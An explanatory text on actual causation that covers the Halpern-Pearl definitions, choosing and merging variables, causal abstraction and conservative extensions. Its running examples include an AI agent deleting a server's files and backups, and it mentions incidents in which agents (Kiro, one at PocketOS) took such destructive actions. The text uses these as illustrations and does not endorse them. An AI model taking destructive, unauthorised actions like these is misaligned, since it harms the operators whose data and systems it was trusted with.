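Halpern calls variables like D and E "structuring" variables because they help someone structure a causal story. They need not correspond to separate objects. For example, a circuit for Spohn's story has batteries at A and B, a switch at S and a bulb at C, but no component for D or E.

Still, D can't just be shorthand for "A is on and the switch points to it", because setting D to 0 while A = 1 and S = 0 would then be a contradiction. Halpern, who credits Hitchcock with stressing the point, holds that adding a variable commits a modeler to the possibility of intervening on it. The intervention could correspond to a faulty connection on A's side of the switch in the circuit, or to a crash in the process that executes the agent's commands on the server. The two stories share the equation for C, so they differ only in what such interventions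 would do.

An investigator can therefore ask of any added variable what one would have to break, block or replace to change it while leaving its inputs alone. This is easy to answer in the ranch example, because somebody could refuse to apply the first rule even though the first two voters agree. The lamp example is harder. Under the 2015 version, A is a cause in the second story only because of a witness with A at 0, B and C at −1, and NOT(1) held at 0. In that witness no switch is at 1, yet the variable for "no switch is at 1" is set to false. This makes sense if NOT(1) is the state of a relay that can jam. Halpern thinks variables like this are meaningful even without a physical counterpart, but it's difficult to see what intervening on one would then mean.

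### Taking a variable as given

A modeller can also change the verdict by making an existing variable exogenous, so that the context sets its value. The HP definition varies only endogenous variables, so an exogenous variable cannot be a cause or part of a contingency.

In Jonathan Livengood's example, the Republican candidate easily wins a district. Jill, who usually votes Democrat, stays home in disgust. Jack, who usually votes Republican, stays home because his vote would make no difference. If the model lets everyone vote for anyone, the 2005 version counts both abstentions as causes of the Republican victory, because a Democratic vote from either person would have mattered had the race been close. Halpern's alternative model makes people's preferences exogenous and only whether they vote endogenous. Jack can then vote only for the Republican, which can never make the Republican lose,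 so his abstention is no longer a cause, while Jill's still is.

Livengood also considers a vote of 17 for candidate A, 2 for B and none for C. Under the 2005 version, the two votes for B are causes of A's victory, because if eight of A's voters had chosen C, making the count 9–2–8, one of B's voters could have forced a tie by switching to C. Without C in the race, the votes for B are not causes. Halpern suggests treating the votes of staunch supporters as exogenous, comparing this to how analysts of a close vote in Congress talk about the swing voters. He admits the approach is rather draconian because it leaves no room for degrees of loyalty, and prefers to rank some votes as less normal than others.

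Likewise, if an engineer includes the loose access controls in a model of the Amazon outage but takes them as given, the engineer cannot identify them as a cause, whatever the model implies about Kiro's decision.

### General advice

Halpern and Hitchcock think some choices of variables are plainly bad, though they don't think there is a single correct set. They judge a choice by whether the resulting equations are wrong, misleading or incomplete about what interventions would do.

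Two variables should not stand for logically related events. If one stands for "Martha says hello" and the other for "Martha says hello loudly", no intervention can turn off the first and leave the second on. For the same reason, a model of the server should not have separate variables for "the agent issues a delete command" and "the agent issues a delete command for the whole folder".

The values of a single variable, on the other hand, should exclude one another. Suppose a modeller replaces AD and JD with one variable for whether the agent's or the job's command did the deleting. This variable has no value for "both" or "neither", so the modeller can no longer represent the contingency in which the agent sends no command and the job's command deletes nothing. The agent's command counted as a cause under the 2015 version because of that contingency.

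A variable also needs enough values to represent the rules of the case. In one well-known example, a sergeant and a major both order soldiers to march, and the soldiers obey the major whenever the orders conflict. If the only values are "orders a march" and "gives no order", the orders can't conflict, so the equations can't include the major's priority. Adding a third value, "gives some other order", solves this. Values can also presuppose facts. If a variable's only values are that Jones dies just before his 80th birthday and that he lives on, both presuppose that he was born, so his birth can't count as a cause of his death.

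States at different times usually need different variables. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a careless camper who will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and who will start a fire if he goes. If C stands for "he goes camping" and a single variable F stands for "there is a fire", the equations are C = 1 − F and F = C, which have no solution. With F₁ for a fire in May and F₂ for a fire in June, they become C = 1 − F₁ and F₂ = C × (1 − F₁), which have a solution for either value of F₁.

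Halpern and Hitchcock offer only an intuition about how many variables are enough, which is that a new variable matters when it opens a new causal path. A variable for a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire only adds a step to an existing path, so the verdict stays the same. Adding AD and JD created a new path from the agent's command through JD to the loss, and the verdict changed.

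### Can an analyst get any verdict?

Halpern says that without constraints it is easy to add variables and get whatever result one likes. For example, the job's command is not a cause in the refined model of the file deletion. Under the 2005 version, it becomes a cause again if we add a variable K with K = J and let L = AD ∨ JD ∨ K. Halpern calls a move like this cheating, since it gives the job a new way to delete files. It also changes what the model implies about the old variables. When J = 1 and AD = JD = 0, the files survive in the refined model but are lost in the new one.

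Halpern therefore asks that an extended model be a conservative extension, meaning that it leaves every relation among the old variables unchanged. This excludes K but doesn't settle the verdict on A, because the model with D and E and the model with D′ and E′ are both conservative extensions of Spohn's small model and give different verdicts. Halpern also proves that a verdict can alternate endlessly along a series of such extensions.

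Critics have accused Halpern of adjusting his models to fit the answers he wants. In their review of his 2016 book *Actual Causality*, Rosenberg and Glymour object to his treatment of normality in the rock-throwing case. If the world in which Billy throws and misses is abnormal, it threatens the verdict on Suzy, and Halpern then suggests that that world isn't so abnormal. They summarise this style of argument as "I need it to be the case that p; therefore, p".

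Another of their cases raises the same suspicion about variables. A gang leader orders his men to join him in a shooting, they obey, and any one of the shots would have killed the victim. With the leader X and one follower Y, the equations are Y = X and Z = X ∨ Y. Under the 2015 version, only the leader's act is a cause, because without it nobody shoots. The follower's shot isn't part of any cause, which Rosenberg and Glymour find morally intolerable. Halpern's own technique could remove the problem by adding variables for "only the leader shoots", "only the follower shoots" and "both shoot", and letting Z be 1 if any of them is 1. Holding the first variable at its actual value of 0 then makes the follower's shot a cause. The extension is conservative and its equations are true, so a prosecutor and a defence lawyer could each present a correct model and disagree about whether the follower's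 shot was a cause.

Halpern replies to the general worry by saying that the modeller must justify the variables by how well they capture the story. Halpern and Hitchcock add that a lawyer who blames faulty brakes has to defend the model, and that the other side needs to know what counts as a legitimate attack on it. This requirement constrains the choice of variables when there is independent evidence about the mechanism. For example, whether the server selects between two command queues depends on its code, and an engineer can disable one queue and see what happens. Someone who proposed D′ and E′ for that server would be demonstrably wrong.

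The reply is weaker when people dispute the story, or when the story doesn't settle which variables to use. In the gang's case everybody agrees on what happened, and the question is whether it matters that two people shot instead of one. Halpern and Pearl conceded in 2001 that they had no general theory for making such choices, and in the later version of their paper they wrote that the choice of model is ultimately subjective and depends partly on the model's purpose. Sometimes an investigator also has no mechanism to inspect. If the investigator could set A, B and S and observe C, but could not look inside the device, all eight experiments would give the same results for Spohn's switch and Halpern's alternative, so the results wouldn't show whether A was a cause.

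## Deciding how finely to divide the world

Besides adding variables, a modeller can split or merge the values of existing ones, or swap one variable for another. Suppose an AI agent that controls a building's heating warms a room from 20 to 24 degrees. Two different models could both describe this accurately. One has a variable T for the temperature in degrees, and in it the agent's action is a but-for cause of T = 24. The other has only a variable H for whether the room is above 25 degrees. H is 0 with or without the action, so the agent has no effect in this model.

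A cut-off like this makes the agent's effect depend on what else is heating the room. Suppose sunshine adds 2 degrees, so T = 20 + 4G + 2S, where G is 1 if the agent turns the heating on and S is 1 if the sun is out. On a cloudy day, turning the heating on makes no difference to H. On a sunny day, the same action brings the room to 26 degrees and is a but-for cause of H = 1.

A coarse variable like H can hide small contributions. If seven agents each add 1 degree, the room reaches 27 degrees, and H would still be 1 without any one of them. No agent is then a but-for cause of H = 1. The 2005 version of the HP definition still counts each agent as a cause, because H would depend on that agent if one of the others had added no heat. The 2015 version counts only pairs of agents, as joint causes. But each agent is a but-for cause of T = 27, since the room would have reached only 26 degrees without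 it.

A very fine scale has the opposite fault. If T is accurate to a thousandth of a degree, a laptop left running is also a but-for cause of the exact temperature. Whether the cut-off does any harm depends on what else the temperature affects. H is enough if the only thing that matters is an alarm that sounds above 25 degrees, but not if the room contains medicines that spoil at 23.

### Variables that mix different things

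Merging is more troublesome when a variable adds up things with different effects. The standard example is total cholesterol. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, treat it as the sum of two kinds, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. They call a manipulation of a variable ambiguous when specifying the variable's value does not settle the values of the underlying causes. They give two sets of invented figures for the risk of heart disease:

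| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk if the two kinds have opposite effects | Risk if only the total matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 40% | 10% |
| high | low | medium | 10% | 30% |
| low | high | medium | 80% | 30% |
| high | high | high | 30% | 80% |

Because LDL and HDL cholesterol have opposite effects on heart disease, setting total cholesterol to medium can result in a risk of 10% or 80%, depending on how one does it. The rate in the imaginary population is about 48%, so the same instruction can help or harm. Among people observed to have medium total cholesterol, 61% have heart disease, because most of them have high LDL, and that rate doesn't predict the result of either intervention.

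Spirtes and Scheines suggest several ways to answer what manipulating total cholesterol would do. One could report the whole range of effects, put probabilities on the underlying values, or say "can't tell". Reporting a single figure would be misleading, but they point out that a randomised trial would give just that, and nothing in the results would show that they depended on how the experimenters changed the total. Real trials ran into this problem. According to Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, some diet experiments found that higher total cholesterol lowered the risk of heart disease, and others found that it raised the risk.

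In the last column, the manipulation's effect is unambiguous because both ways of reaching a medium total give a risk of 30%. But if another disease depends on HDL alone, the same manipulation still has an ambiguous effect on that disease. A mixed variable can therefore be good enough for one outcome and not for another. Allowing for ambiguous manipulations also makes it harder to learn from data. For a case with opposite effects and four measured variables, Spirtes and Scheines list twelve questions about what affects what. The answer is "can't tell" for six of them if all manipulations are unambiguous, and for ten if some may be ambiguous.

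One remedy is to keep the total in the model along with its parts. In *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023), setting the total alone contradicts the requirement that it equal the sum of its parts, unless the modeller disconnects the equation for at least one part. If that part is LDL, LDL absorbs the whole change, and the intervention is no longer ambiguous. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that a model of only total cholesterol and heart disease, without the parts, may have no adequate causal graph. The two are correlated, but an arrow in either direction gives wrong predictions for some of the interventions the paper considers.

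Physicians normally report total cholesterol, and LDL is hard to measure directly. Similarly, it is easier to measure how many gigabytes were deleted from a server than to determine what the files contained. If that number counts temporary files and customer records together, the question "what if the agent had deleted ten gigabytes?" has no single answer, because the effect depends on which files were deleted.

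### Causes with too much detail

The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with enough detail to account for the effect and no more. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, for example, the cause of its pecking at a scarlet object is that the object is red, not that it is scarlet. The HP definition does not require this. Suppose the agent deleted the files with a single command for the whole folder, but could have used one command per file. Let C be 0 for no deletion, 1 for the folder command and 2 for the file-by-file method, and let L = 1 (the files are lost) whenever C is not 0. C = 1 is then a but-for cause of the loss, because the files survive under C ← 0. They would also be lost under C ← 2, but the definition needs only one alternative value that makes a difference.

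The minimality condition, AC3, doesn't help, because it can only drop whole variables from a cause, not replace "the folder command" with "some delete command". Yablo's principle would favour the original variable A, which records only whether the agent issued a delete command. This matters because an administrator who reads that the folder command caused the loss may block that command and leave the other method available.

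Proportionality depends on the outcome being explained. If the question is why the files were gone within a second, and only the folder command is that fast, then C = 1 has the right amount of detail. We therefore can't use the principle to choose the variables until we have said what needs explaining.

Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, distinguish two grounds for merging values. One, which resembles Yablo's, is that the values have the same effect on whatever comes next, as the two delete methods do. The other, which doesn't, is that earlier causes affect the values in the same way. In their example of this second ground, 100 people vote on a proposition after a campaign has run some of its advertisements. A group's votes can be replaced by their total if, once the total is known, the pattern of individual votes doesn't depend on which advertisements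 ran. The total then preserves all of the advertisements' effect on that group's votes.

These two grounds can favour different variables. Suppose a faulty command makes an agent delete files at random, so the command affects how many files are deleted but not which ones. The number of deleted files then captures the command's whole influence. But it's a poor guide to the harm, which depends on whether those files were important.

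### Hall's substituted variable

The philosopher Ned Hall devised an example to show that a bad choice of variables gives unreasonable verdicts. Halpern's simplified version has four variables, A, B, D and E, where B = A, E = D, and A and D are both 1. A = 1 causes B = 1, and D = 1 causes E = 1. Neither pair affects the other, so D = 1 does not cause B = 1.

We can replace A with X, which is 1 if A and D agree and 0 if they differ. No information is lost, because X and D together determine A. The new equation sets B to 1 when X = D and to 0 otherwise, the equation E = D is unchanged, and the context sets both X and D to 1. Setting D to 0 leaves X at 1, so the two differ and B becomes 0, which means D = 1 is now a but-for cause of B = 1.

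Hall calls this result "plainly silly", and thinks that insisting causal claims are always relative to a model makes it no less silly. Halpern agrees that it is silly if the original model is the right picture of the world. But he describes two ways of polling voters, each of which fits one of the models. B records whether Betty prefers the Democrats, and E does the same for Edward. In the first, Alice asks Betty and David asks Edward, and the office records what they report (A and D). David's report then has no influence on Betty's record. In the second, nobody asks Betty. Xavier asks Carol, who knows only that Betty and Edward have the same preference. The office combines this (X) with David's report that Edward prefers the Democrats and concludes that Betty does too. It is then reasonable to call David's report a cause of what the office recorded for Betty.

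Halpern's reply works because the two models give different results for the same experiment. If David had reported the opposite, Betty's record would have stayed the same in one office and changed in the other. So replacing A with X changed the effect of intervening on D as well as the description of the situation.

### Comparing a coarse model with a detailed one

Causal abstraction makes this kind of check systematic. It is a mapping from a detailed causal model to a coarser one under which interventions on the two agree. Rubenstein and colleagues define one form of it, an exact transformation, using two functions. The function τ translates each state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse model, and ω translates each allowed intervention i. The requirement is that

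P_H^{ω(i)} = τ(P_L^i) for every allowed i.

Here P_L^i is the probability distribution over detailed states after intervention i, and P_H^{ω(i)} is the distribution over coarse states after the translated intervention ω(i). Intervening on the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same answer as summarising first and then intervening on the summary. For a heated gas, one could change the motion of every particle and compute the new temperature and pressure, or reason about temperature and pressure directly. Every allowed intervention on the coarse model must also be the translation of some allowed intervention on the detailed model. Finally, ω must preserve order, so that if one intervention extends another, its translation extends the other's translation.

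Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that this definition is too permissive. Two completely unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other if each has only one possible context and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. Choosing ω separately from τ can also hide real differences. Hall's case illustrates both problems. Suppose A and D are certain to be 1, and the only allowed interventions are doing nothing and D ← 0, which ω translates as "set both D and X to 0". The substituted model then gives B = 1, as the original does, and counts as an exact transformation of it.

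Beckers and Halpern's own notion, τ-abstraction, rules this out. The models must agree in every context, and τ itself determines how to translate an intervention. Since D is the same variable in both of Hall's models, D ← 0 must translate to D ← 0, and the models then disagree about B. Beckers and Halpern also require τ to reach every coarse state, because otherwise the supposedly coarser model could contain possibilities with no counterpart in the detailed one. In a strong abstraction, every intervention on the coarse variables must correspond to something in the detailed model. Counts of the black pixels in the upper half and the left half of an image fail this test, because the halves overlap and nobody can blacken the whole upper half while leaving the left half white. The strictest notion, constructive abstraction, also sorts the detailed variables into separate groups, one for each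 coarse variable, and may discard some. Beckers and Halpern expect it to be the most useful in practice.

In the file deletion example, let L = A ∨ J, and merge the two commands into P, "some process issues a delete command", with L = P. Setting both commands to 0 corresponds to P ← 0 and saves the files in both models. Any other setting of the pair corresponds to P ← 1 and loses the files in both. But A ← 0 alone doesn't determine whether P is 0 or 1, so τ translates it as no intervention. If the job was switched off that night, A ← 0 saves the files in the detailed model, while the merged model, with no intervention, still loses them. The merged model is therefore an abstraction only if the modeller excludes interventions that set one command to 0 and leave the other to its equation, but those interventions are needed to test whether the agent caused the loss.

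Beckers and Halpern take an example from Rubenstein and colleagues that gives an exact condition for sums and averages: the average of several causes can replace them if each has the same total effect on the outcomes and interventions set all of them together. LDL and HDL fail this condition because they have opposite effects. Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu (2024), in *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models*, prove a related condition for strong abstractions in which all the equations and τ are linear. If one coarse variable directly affects another, every detailed variable in the first must have a path to some detailed variable in the second, and the path must not pass through any other variable that the summary uses. If customers complain about missing records but never about missing temporary files, a variable that adds the two cannot be a cause of complaints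 in such a model.

### Whether verdicts carry over

Two models can give the same results under interventions and still differ on which events are actual causes. The coarse model of the file deletion, L = A ∨ J, is a τ-abstraction of the refined model with AD and JD if interventions are limited to A, J and L, since every such intervention has the same result in both. Yet under the 2005 version, the job's command is a cause in the coarse model but not in the refined one, because condition (b) depends on JD, which the coarse model omits.

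Hall's problem also comes back when the modeller corrects the equations so that X responds to D as it really would, and changing D alone ends the agreement with A. Setting D to 0 then makes X equal to 0, and B correctly stays at 1. But both the 2005 and the 2015 versions allow the investigator to hold X at its actual value of 1. With X at 1 and D at 0, B is 0, so D = 1 is still a cause of B = 1. B changes because A has to change along with D to keep the agreement fixed. The corrected model predicts the results of these interventions accurately but still leads to the conclusion that Hall found silly.

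The coarse model needs further restrictions for verdicts to carry over. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, supply some for computer-controlled systems. They adapt a form of the HP definition with the 2001 condition (b) to recorded runs of a system. In one example, a car in a valley has to reach a flag on the hill to its right. The controller accelerates right at the first step in one failed run. In another run, it accelerates left first, gains momentum and reaches the flag. Accelerating right at the first step is a cause of the failure in that set of runs.

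Their algorithm uses two simplified models. The first contains only some of the recorded runs, and the algorithm searches it for a run where the candidate cause comes before the failure and a run where neither happens. The second merges similar states, so it allows every run the detailed model allows and possibly more. The algorithm uses this second model to check that the failure follows in every sufficiently similar run where the cause occurs. If either check fails, the algorithm makes that model more detailed and tries again. The paper proves that any cause found this way is also a cause in the detailed model, because every run in the first model is a run of the full system, and anything true of every run in the second is true of every run of the full system.

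The theorem comes with conditions:

- Merging states must not blur differences in the variables on the causal path. Dropping JD from the server model would violate this.
- The algorithm leaves out AC3, so a reported cause may contain irrelevant parts.
- The verdict holds only relative to the runs supplied, which usually include only some of the possible ones.
- The search may never finish, so failing to find a cause doesn't show that there is none.

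The method was several orders of magnitude faster than a direct search on a neural-network controller for the car, a simulated lunar lander and an F-16 autopilot simulator.

*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) extends the approach to systems with chance, using Luke Fenton-Glynn's definition, which requires a cause to make its effect more probable. The paper also shows how thresholds can hide a cause. In its version of the car example, the probability of failing by way of one state is 0.345, and the probability of failing without passing through it is 0.15, so being in that state is a cause of the failure. The initial coarse model records only whether the speed is at least 0.03 and whether the position is at least 0.3, 0.4 or 0.6. It therefore groups that state with two others, even though the probability of failure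 from the three states ranges from 0.2 to 0.9.

To be safe, the algorithm compares the lowest possible probability of failing with the cause to the highest possible probability without it. The car enters the merged state half the time, so the lowest value is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is less than 0.15, and the algorithm finds no cause. After it splits the merged state into its three parts, the figures are 0.345 and 0.15 again, and it finds the cause. Merging states can therefore hide a cause from this method, but Rafieioskouei and colleagues prove that any cause found in the coarse model is also a cause in the detailed one, provided the merging preserves the background conditions that the definition holds fixed, or the algorithm handles each set of conditions separately. The method still needs well-chosen initial thresholds, since poor ones may merge states where the failure has happened with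 states where it hasn't.

### Extending a coarse model until it is sufficient

An investigator may know which coarse variables to start with but not what else the model needs. Massidda, Bacciu and Magliacane (2026) study this problem for linear models in *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions*. They aim for causal sufficiency, which means that the model includes every common cause of two or more of its variables. A detailed model can have this property while its summary lacks it. For example, a summary that keeps only a treatment variable and an outcome variable may leave out something that influences both.

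Their algorithm takes the detailed causal graph and the chosen coarse variables and lists every minimal sufficient extension. Such an extension is a set of additional coarse variables that makes the model sufficient, and from which none can be removed without losing sufficiency. There may be several, or none. In one of their examples, two detailed variables influence both of the chosen ones, and a third is upstream of those two. Combining the two into one new variable is enough. If they stay separate, the third needs its own variable too, for a total of three new variables. Both extensions are minimal, despite their different sizes, because neither would still be sufficient if a variable were removed.

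A second version of the algorithm uses data to choose between extensions. It estimates how much each detailed variable contributes to the variables already chosen and groups those whose contributions are proportional. At most one extension has no two new variables with proportional effects. If such an extension exists and the estimates are exact, the algorithm provably recovers it. On synthetic data that met this condition, the algorithm recovered the missing variables from finite samples.

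Sufficiency in this sense helps estimate general effects, but it doesn't settle which event was an actual cause. If an administrator's order prompted both the agent and the job on the server, the order would be a common cause, and a sufficient model would have to include it. JD, the variable that rules out the job as a cause, lies between the job's command and the loss. It isn't a common cause of anything in the coarse model, so a model can be causally sufficient without it.

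## Checking whether a verdict survives added variables

With the variable JD added, the scheduled job no longer counts as a cause of the files' deletion, but adding another variable might make it count as one again. An investigator can't try every possible variable, but there are proofs that some verdicts survive any addition that preserves the relations among the existing variables, and that others may keep changing indefinitely as variables are added. Whether a verdict is sure to survive depends on the version of the HP definition and on what the witness changes.

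### What an extension leaves unchanged

Halpern defines a conservative extension, which leaves the relations among the old variables unchanged, by comparing interventions. Write (M, u) ⊨ ψ for "ψ is true in model M and context u", and [W ← w]ψ for "ψ would be true if W were set to w". Let V be the set of endogenous variables of M. A model M′ is a conservative extension of M if it has the same exogenous variables, its endogenous variables include all of V, and, for every context u, every variable X in V and every setting w of the others,

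Let M be a causal model with variables V, and let M′ be a model that adds variables to M. The two models agree on the original variables if, for every X in V, setting all the other variables in V to the same values in both models gives X the same value in both. Formally, for every context u, every X in V, every value x of X and every setting w of the other variables: (M, u) ⊨ [W ← w](X = x) if and only if (M′, u) ⊨ [W ← w](X = x), where W = V − {X}.

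This means that if we fix all the old variables but one, the remaining one takes the same value in both models. The refined model of the file deletion passes this test. With A and J fixed, L = AD ∨ JD = A ∨ (J ∧ ¬A), which equals A ∨ J, as in the old model. The context still determines A and J.

The exogenous variables stay the same, so the old context must also determine every new variable, directly or through the equations. The definition doesn't cover corrections to the old model. If a log shows that the agent never had permission to delete anything, the equation L = A ∨ J was false, and adding a variable for that permission corrects the model instead of extending it.

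The definition compares the models only when all but one of the old variables are fixed, but Halpern proves that they agree on every causal formula about the old variables, including formulas about interventions on only a few of them. His proof orders the old variables so that each depends only on earlier ones. If the models agree on the first few variables after an intervention, they also agree on the next one. Fixing the earlier variables at the values they already have does not change the next variable, and neither does fixing the later ones, which cannot influence it. With all the other old variables fixed, the definition guarantees that the models agree on this variable.

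A but-for cause therefore remains a cause in every conservative extension. The but-for test is whether [X ← x′]¬φ is true for some x′, and this formula contains only old variables. For example, if the Amazon outage would not have happened without Kiro's decision, adding detail about the access controls can add other causes but cannot stop that decision from being one. Anyone who wants to deny that the decision was a cause must dispute the original equations, bring in normality, or change the model in some other way, such as taking the decision as given.

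Under the 2015 version, the same reasoning covers more than but-for causes. That version tests whether [X ← x′, W ← w*]¬φ is true, where w* are the actual values of the frozen variables W. If all the variables in this formula were already in the original model, its truth value is the same in any conservative extension. A single event that is a cause under the 2015 version therefore remains one in the extension. It also remains a cause under the 2001 and 2005 versions, because any single event that is a cause under the 2015 version is also a cause under those two.

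Other causes under the 2005 version may stop counting as causes when variables are added, because condition (b) also applies to new variables on the causal path. This is why the job's command no longer counted as a cause once JD was added. A single event can lose its status this way only if every witness for it sets some other variable to something other than its actual value.

Joint causes survive added variables less reliably because of the minimality condition, AC3. Under the 2015 version, the two delete commands are a joint cause in the coarse model but not in the refined one, where the agent's command is enough by itself. The pair still passes AC1 and AC2 in the refined model, so some part of it must be a cause there, but a particular member need not be part of that cause, and the job's command is not.

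### A verdict that never settles

Halpern proved for the 2005 version that a verdict can alternate endlessly along a series of conservative extensions. The proof uses a story that Christopher Hitchcock adapted from Eric Hiddleston. An assassin has a lethal poison but decides at the last minute not to use it. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee anyway, and the victim survives. Most people would not call the antidote a cause of the survival.

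To build an endless series of models, we need infinitely many assassins. Let A = 1 if the bodyguard puts in the antidote and B = 1 if the victim survives. For the nth assassin, let Xₙ = 1 if he does not use his poison and Yₙ = 1 if the antidote neutralises his poison. No assassin uses his poison, so Xₙ is always 1 unless someone intervenes. Here is one way to write the models.

| Model | Variable added | Equation for B | Is A = 1 a cause of B = 1 under the 2005 version? |
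|---|---|---|---|
| M₀ | none | B = 1 | no |
| M₁ | X₁ = 1 | B = A ∨ X₁ | yes (witness: X₁ ← 0, A ← 0) |
| M₂ | Y₁ = A ∧ ¬X₁ | B = X₁ ∨ Y₁ | no |
| M₃ | X₂ = 1 | B = (X₁ ∨ Y₁) ∧ (A ∨ X₂) | yes (witness: X₂ ← 0, A ← 0) |
| M₄ | Y₂ = A ∧ ¬X₂ | B = (X₁ ∨ Y₁) ∧ (X₂ ∨ Y₂) | no |

In M₀ there is no assassin, and the victim survives whatever the bodyguard does. M₁ adds an assassin who could have used his poison. If we set X₁ to 0, the victim dies without the antidote and lives with it, which satisfies (a). With the antidote, the victim also lives if we set X₁ back to 1, so (b) holds too. This model has the same form and actual values as the coarse model of the file deletion, L = A ∨ J.

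M₂ adds the step by which the antidote would save the victim. A can now affect B only if X₁ is 0, and only through Y₁. Y₁ was actually 0, because there was no poison to neutralise. If we set X₁ to 0 and return Y₁ to its actual value, the victim dies even though the bodyguard acted, so (b) fails and the antidote is no longer a cause. The second assassin in M₃ gives the antidote a new way to affect whether the victim survives, and M₄ removes this possibility by adding the corresponding step. We can keep adding assassins and steps indefinitely.

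Each model conservatively extends the one before. For instance, X₁ ∨ (A ∧ ¬X₁) is equivalent to A ∨ X₁, so M₂ preserves the relations in M₁. The added assassins don't change what happened, since none of them uses his poison.

Under the 2015 version, the antidote is never a cause by itself in this series, because a witness would have to change some Xₙ from its actual value. But it is repeatedly part of a joint cause. In M₁, setting both A and X₁ to 0 kills the victim, but changing only one of them doesn't. In M₂, X₁ = 1 is a cause by itself, with Y₁ frozen at 0, so the antidote is no longer part of a cause. In M₃, the antidote is again part of a joint cause, this time with X₂ = 1. Anyone who treats being part of a cause as enough for blame or credit therefore gets the same alternating verdicts.

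Halpern finds the result disconcerting but doesn't think it is a problem in practice. A child who believes that throwing a rock is enough to shatter a bottle may later learn that the rock has to hit it, and the child's causal judgements should then change. But few further discoveries should matter, because a new feature is almost certainly irrelevant except in very abnormal circumstances. If it were relevant, we would probably have noticed it sooner.

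This is convincing for bottles, which people have watched break many times. They have less experience to rely on when a company has just given an AI agent access to its servers. The people running PocketOS might not have thought to include the location of their backups in a model until the agent deleted the backups.

### Ruling out abnormal values of new variables

Each "yes" in the table depends on imagining that an assassin who did nothing had poisoned the coffee. If such worlds are less normal than the actual one, the witness fails condition AC2(a⁺), and the verdict never starts to alternate. Halpern proves a theorem based on this observation for the 2005 version with AC2(a⁺).

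The theorem needs two conditions on the normality ordering. First, any world that results from intervening only on old variables must be at least as normal as the actual world in the extended model's ordering exactly when it was in the old one. Second, the new variables must normally obey their equations. In Halpern's terms, (M′, u) respects the equations for a variable if no world in which the variable departs from its equation is at least as normal as the actual world in context u.

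Suppose that M′ is a conservative extension of M and meets both conditions, and that X = x is not a cause of φ in (M, u). X may stand for several variables. The theorem says that one of the following is then true:

- X = x is not a cause of φ in (M′, u).
- Some smaller part of it, X₁ = x₁ with X₁ ⊂ X, was already a cause of φ in (M, u).

This follows from the two ways a witness in M′ can set new variables. If it gives one of them a value that conflicts with that variable's equation, the resulting world is too abnormal to count. If it gives each of them the value its equation would produce anyway, setting them was unnecessary, and the same witness without them would already have worked in M.

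If X is a single variable and X = x is not a cause in M, it is not a cause in M′ either, because a single event has no smaller part that could have been a cause. Even for joint causes, adding variables cannot change the verdict from yes to no and back to yes. If M₂ extends M₁ and M₃ extends M₂ under these conditions, and X = x is a cause in both M₁ and M₃, it is also a cause in M₂.

The sequence no, yes, no remains possible for joint causes, as Halpern shows with an example about voting. A person votes for a candidate (A = 1), and two optical scanners, B and C, record the vote. D collects the scanners' output and is 1 if both recorded the vote. The candidate wins if any of A, B and D is 1:

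B = A, C = A, D = B ∧ C, WIN = A ∨ B ∨ D.

Suppose all worlds in this model are equally normal. If we set A to 0, the result depends on B, so B = 1 is a cause of the win, and the pair B = 1 and C = 1 therefore fails AC3. Next we add D′ = B ∧ ¬A, which means that scanner B records a vote the person did not cast, and let WIN = A ∨ D′ ∨ D. D′ works like JD in the server example. It was actually 0, and when we return it to 0, B = 1 is no longer a cause by itself. The pair is now a cause, because with A at 0 the candidate still wins through D if B and C are both 1, but loses if both are 0. If we also add D″ = D ∧ ¬A and let WIN = A ∨ D′ ∨ D″, the pair is no longer a cause either, because D′ and D″ were both actually 0.

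| Model | B = 1 alone | C = 1 alone | B = 1 and C = 1 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | cause | not a cause | not a cause, because B = 1 is enough |
| with D′ | not a cause | not a cause | cause |
| with D′ and D″ | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |

In the original model, the second scanner's record isn't part of any cause. This is because C can affect the result only through D, and D makes a difference only when B is 0, but then D is 0 too. Adding D′ makes the record part of a joint cause. The guarantee for single events therefore doesn't prevent an added variable from making an event part of a joint cause, even when every new variable normally obeys its equation.

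### What the assumption costs

Halpern says that requiring new variables to obey their equations is a strong assumption. When a new variable gets its value directly from the context, as Xₙ does, the assumption implies that whatever happened to that variable was normal. He thinks this is often reasonable, because the variables we leave out usually have their expected values, which is why we don't notice them.

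After an accident, the overlooked variable may be the one with an unusual value. Suppose an agent makes a backup (A = 1) and the files are available the next morning (B = 1). In the first model nothing threatens the files, so the backup is not a cause of B = 1. An engineer then discovers that the nightly cleanup would have deleted the files if someone had not switched it off, just this once. Let X₁ = 1 if the cleanup is off, so that B = A ∨ X₁. The normal value of X₁ is 0, so the ordering does not respect its equation, and the theorem does not apply. If it would also have been normal for the agent not to make a backup, the backup becomes a cause under the 2005 version.

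The assumption leads to a worse result under the 2015 version. In the refined model of the file deletion, it excludes the witness for the agent's command, because that witness freezes JD at 0 in violation of JD's equation. Setting both commands to 0 without freezing any variable violates neither of the new equations. If that world is normal enough, the two commands are a joint cause, as they were in the coarse model, and the job's command counts as part of the cause even though the job deleted nothing.

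Adding other variables, such as one for which command did the deleting, could not make the agent's command a cause by itself. The argument for the theorem also works for the 2015 version, because a witness that holds a new variable at a value other than the one its equation gives is again too abnormal. Single events that are causes under this version also stay causes, and the first condition on the ordering keeps their witnesses normal enough. Under these conditions, every conservative extension must therefore give the same verdict as the original model on every single event in the original model.

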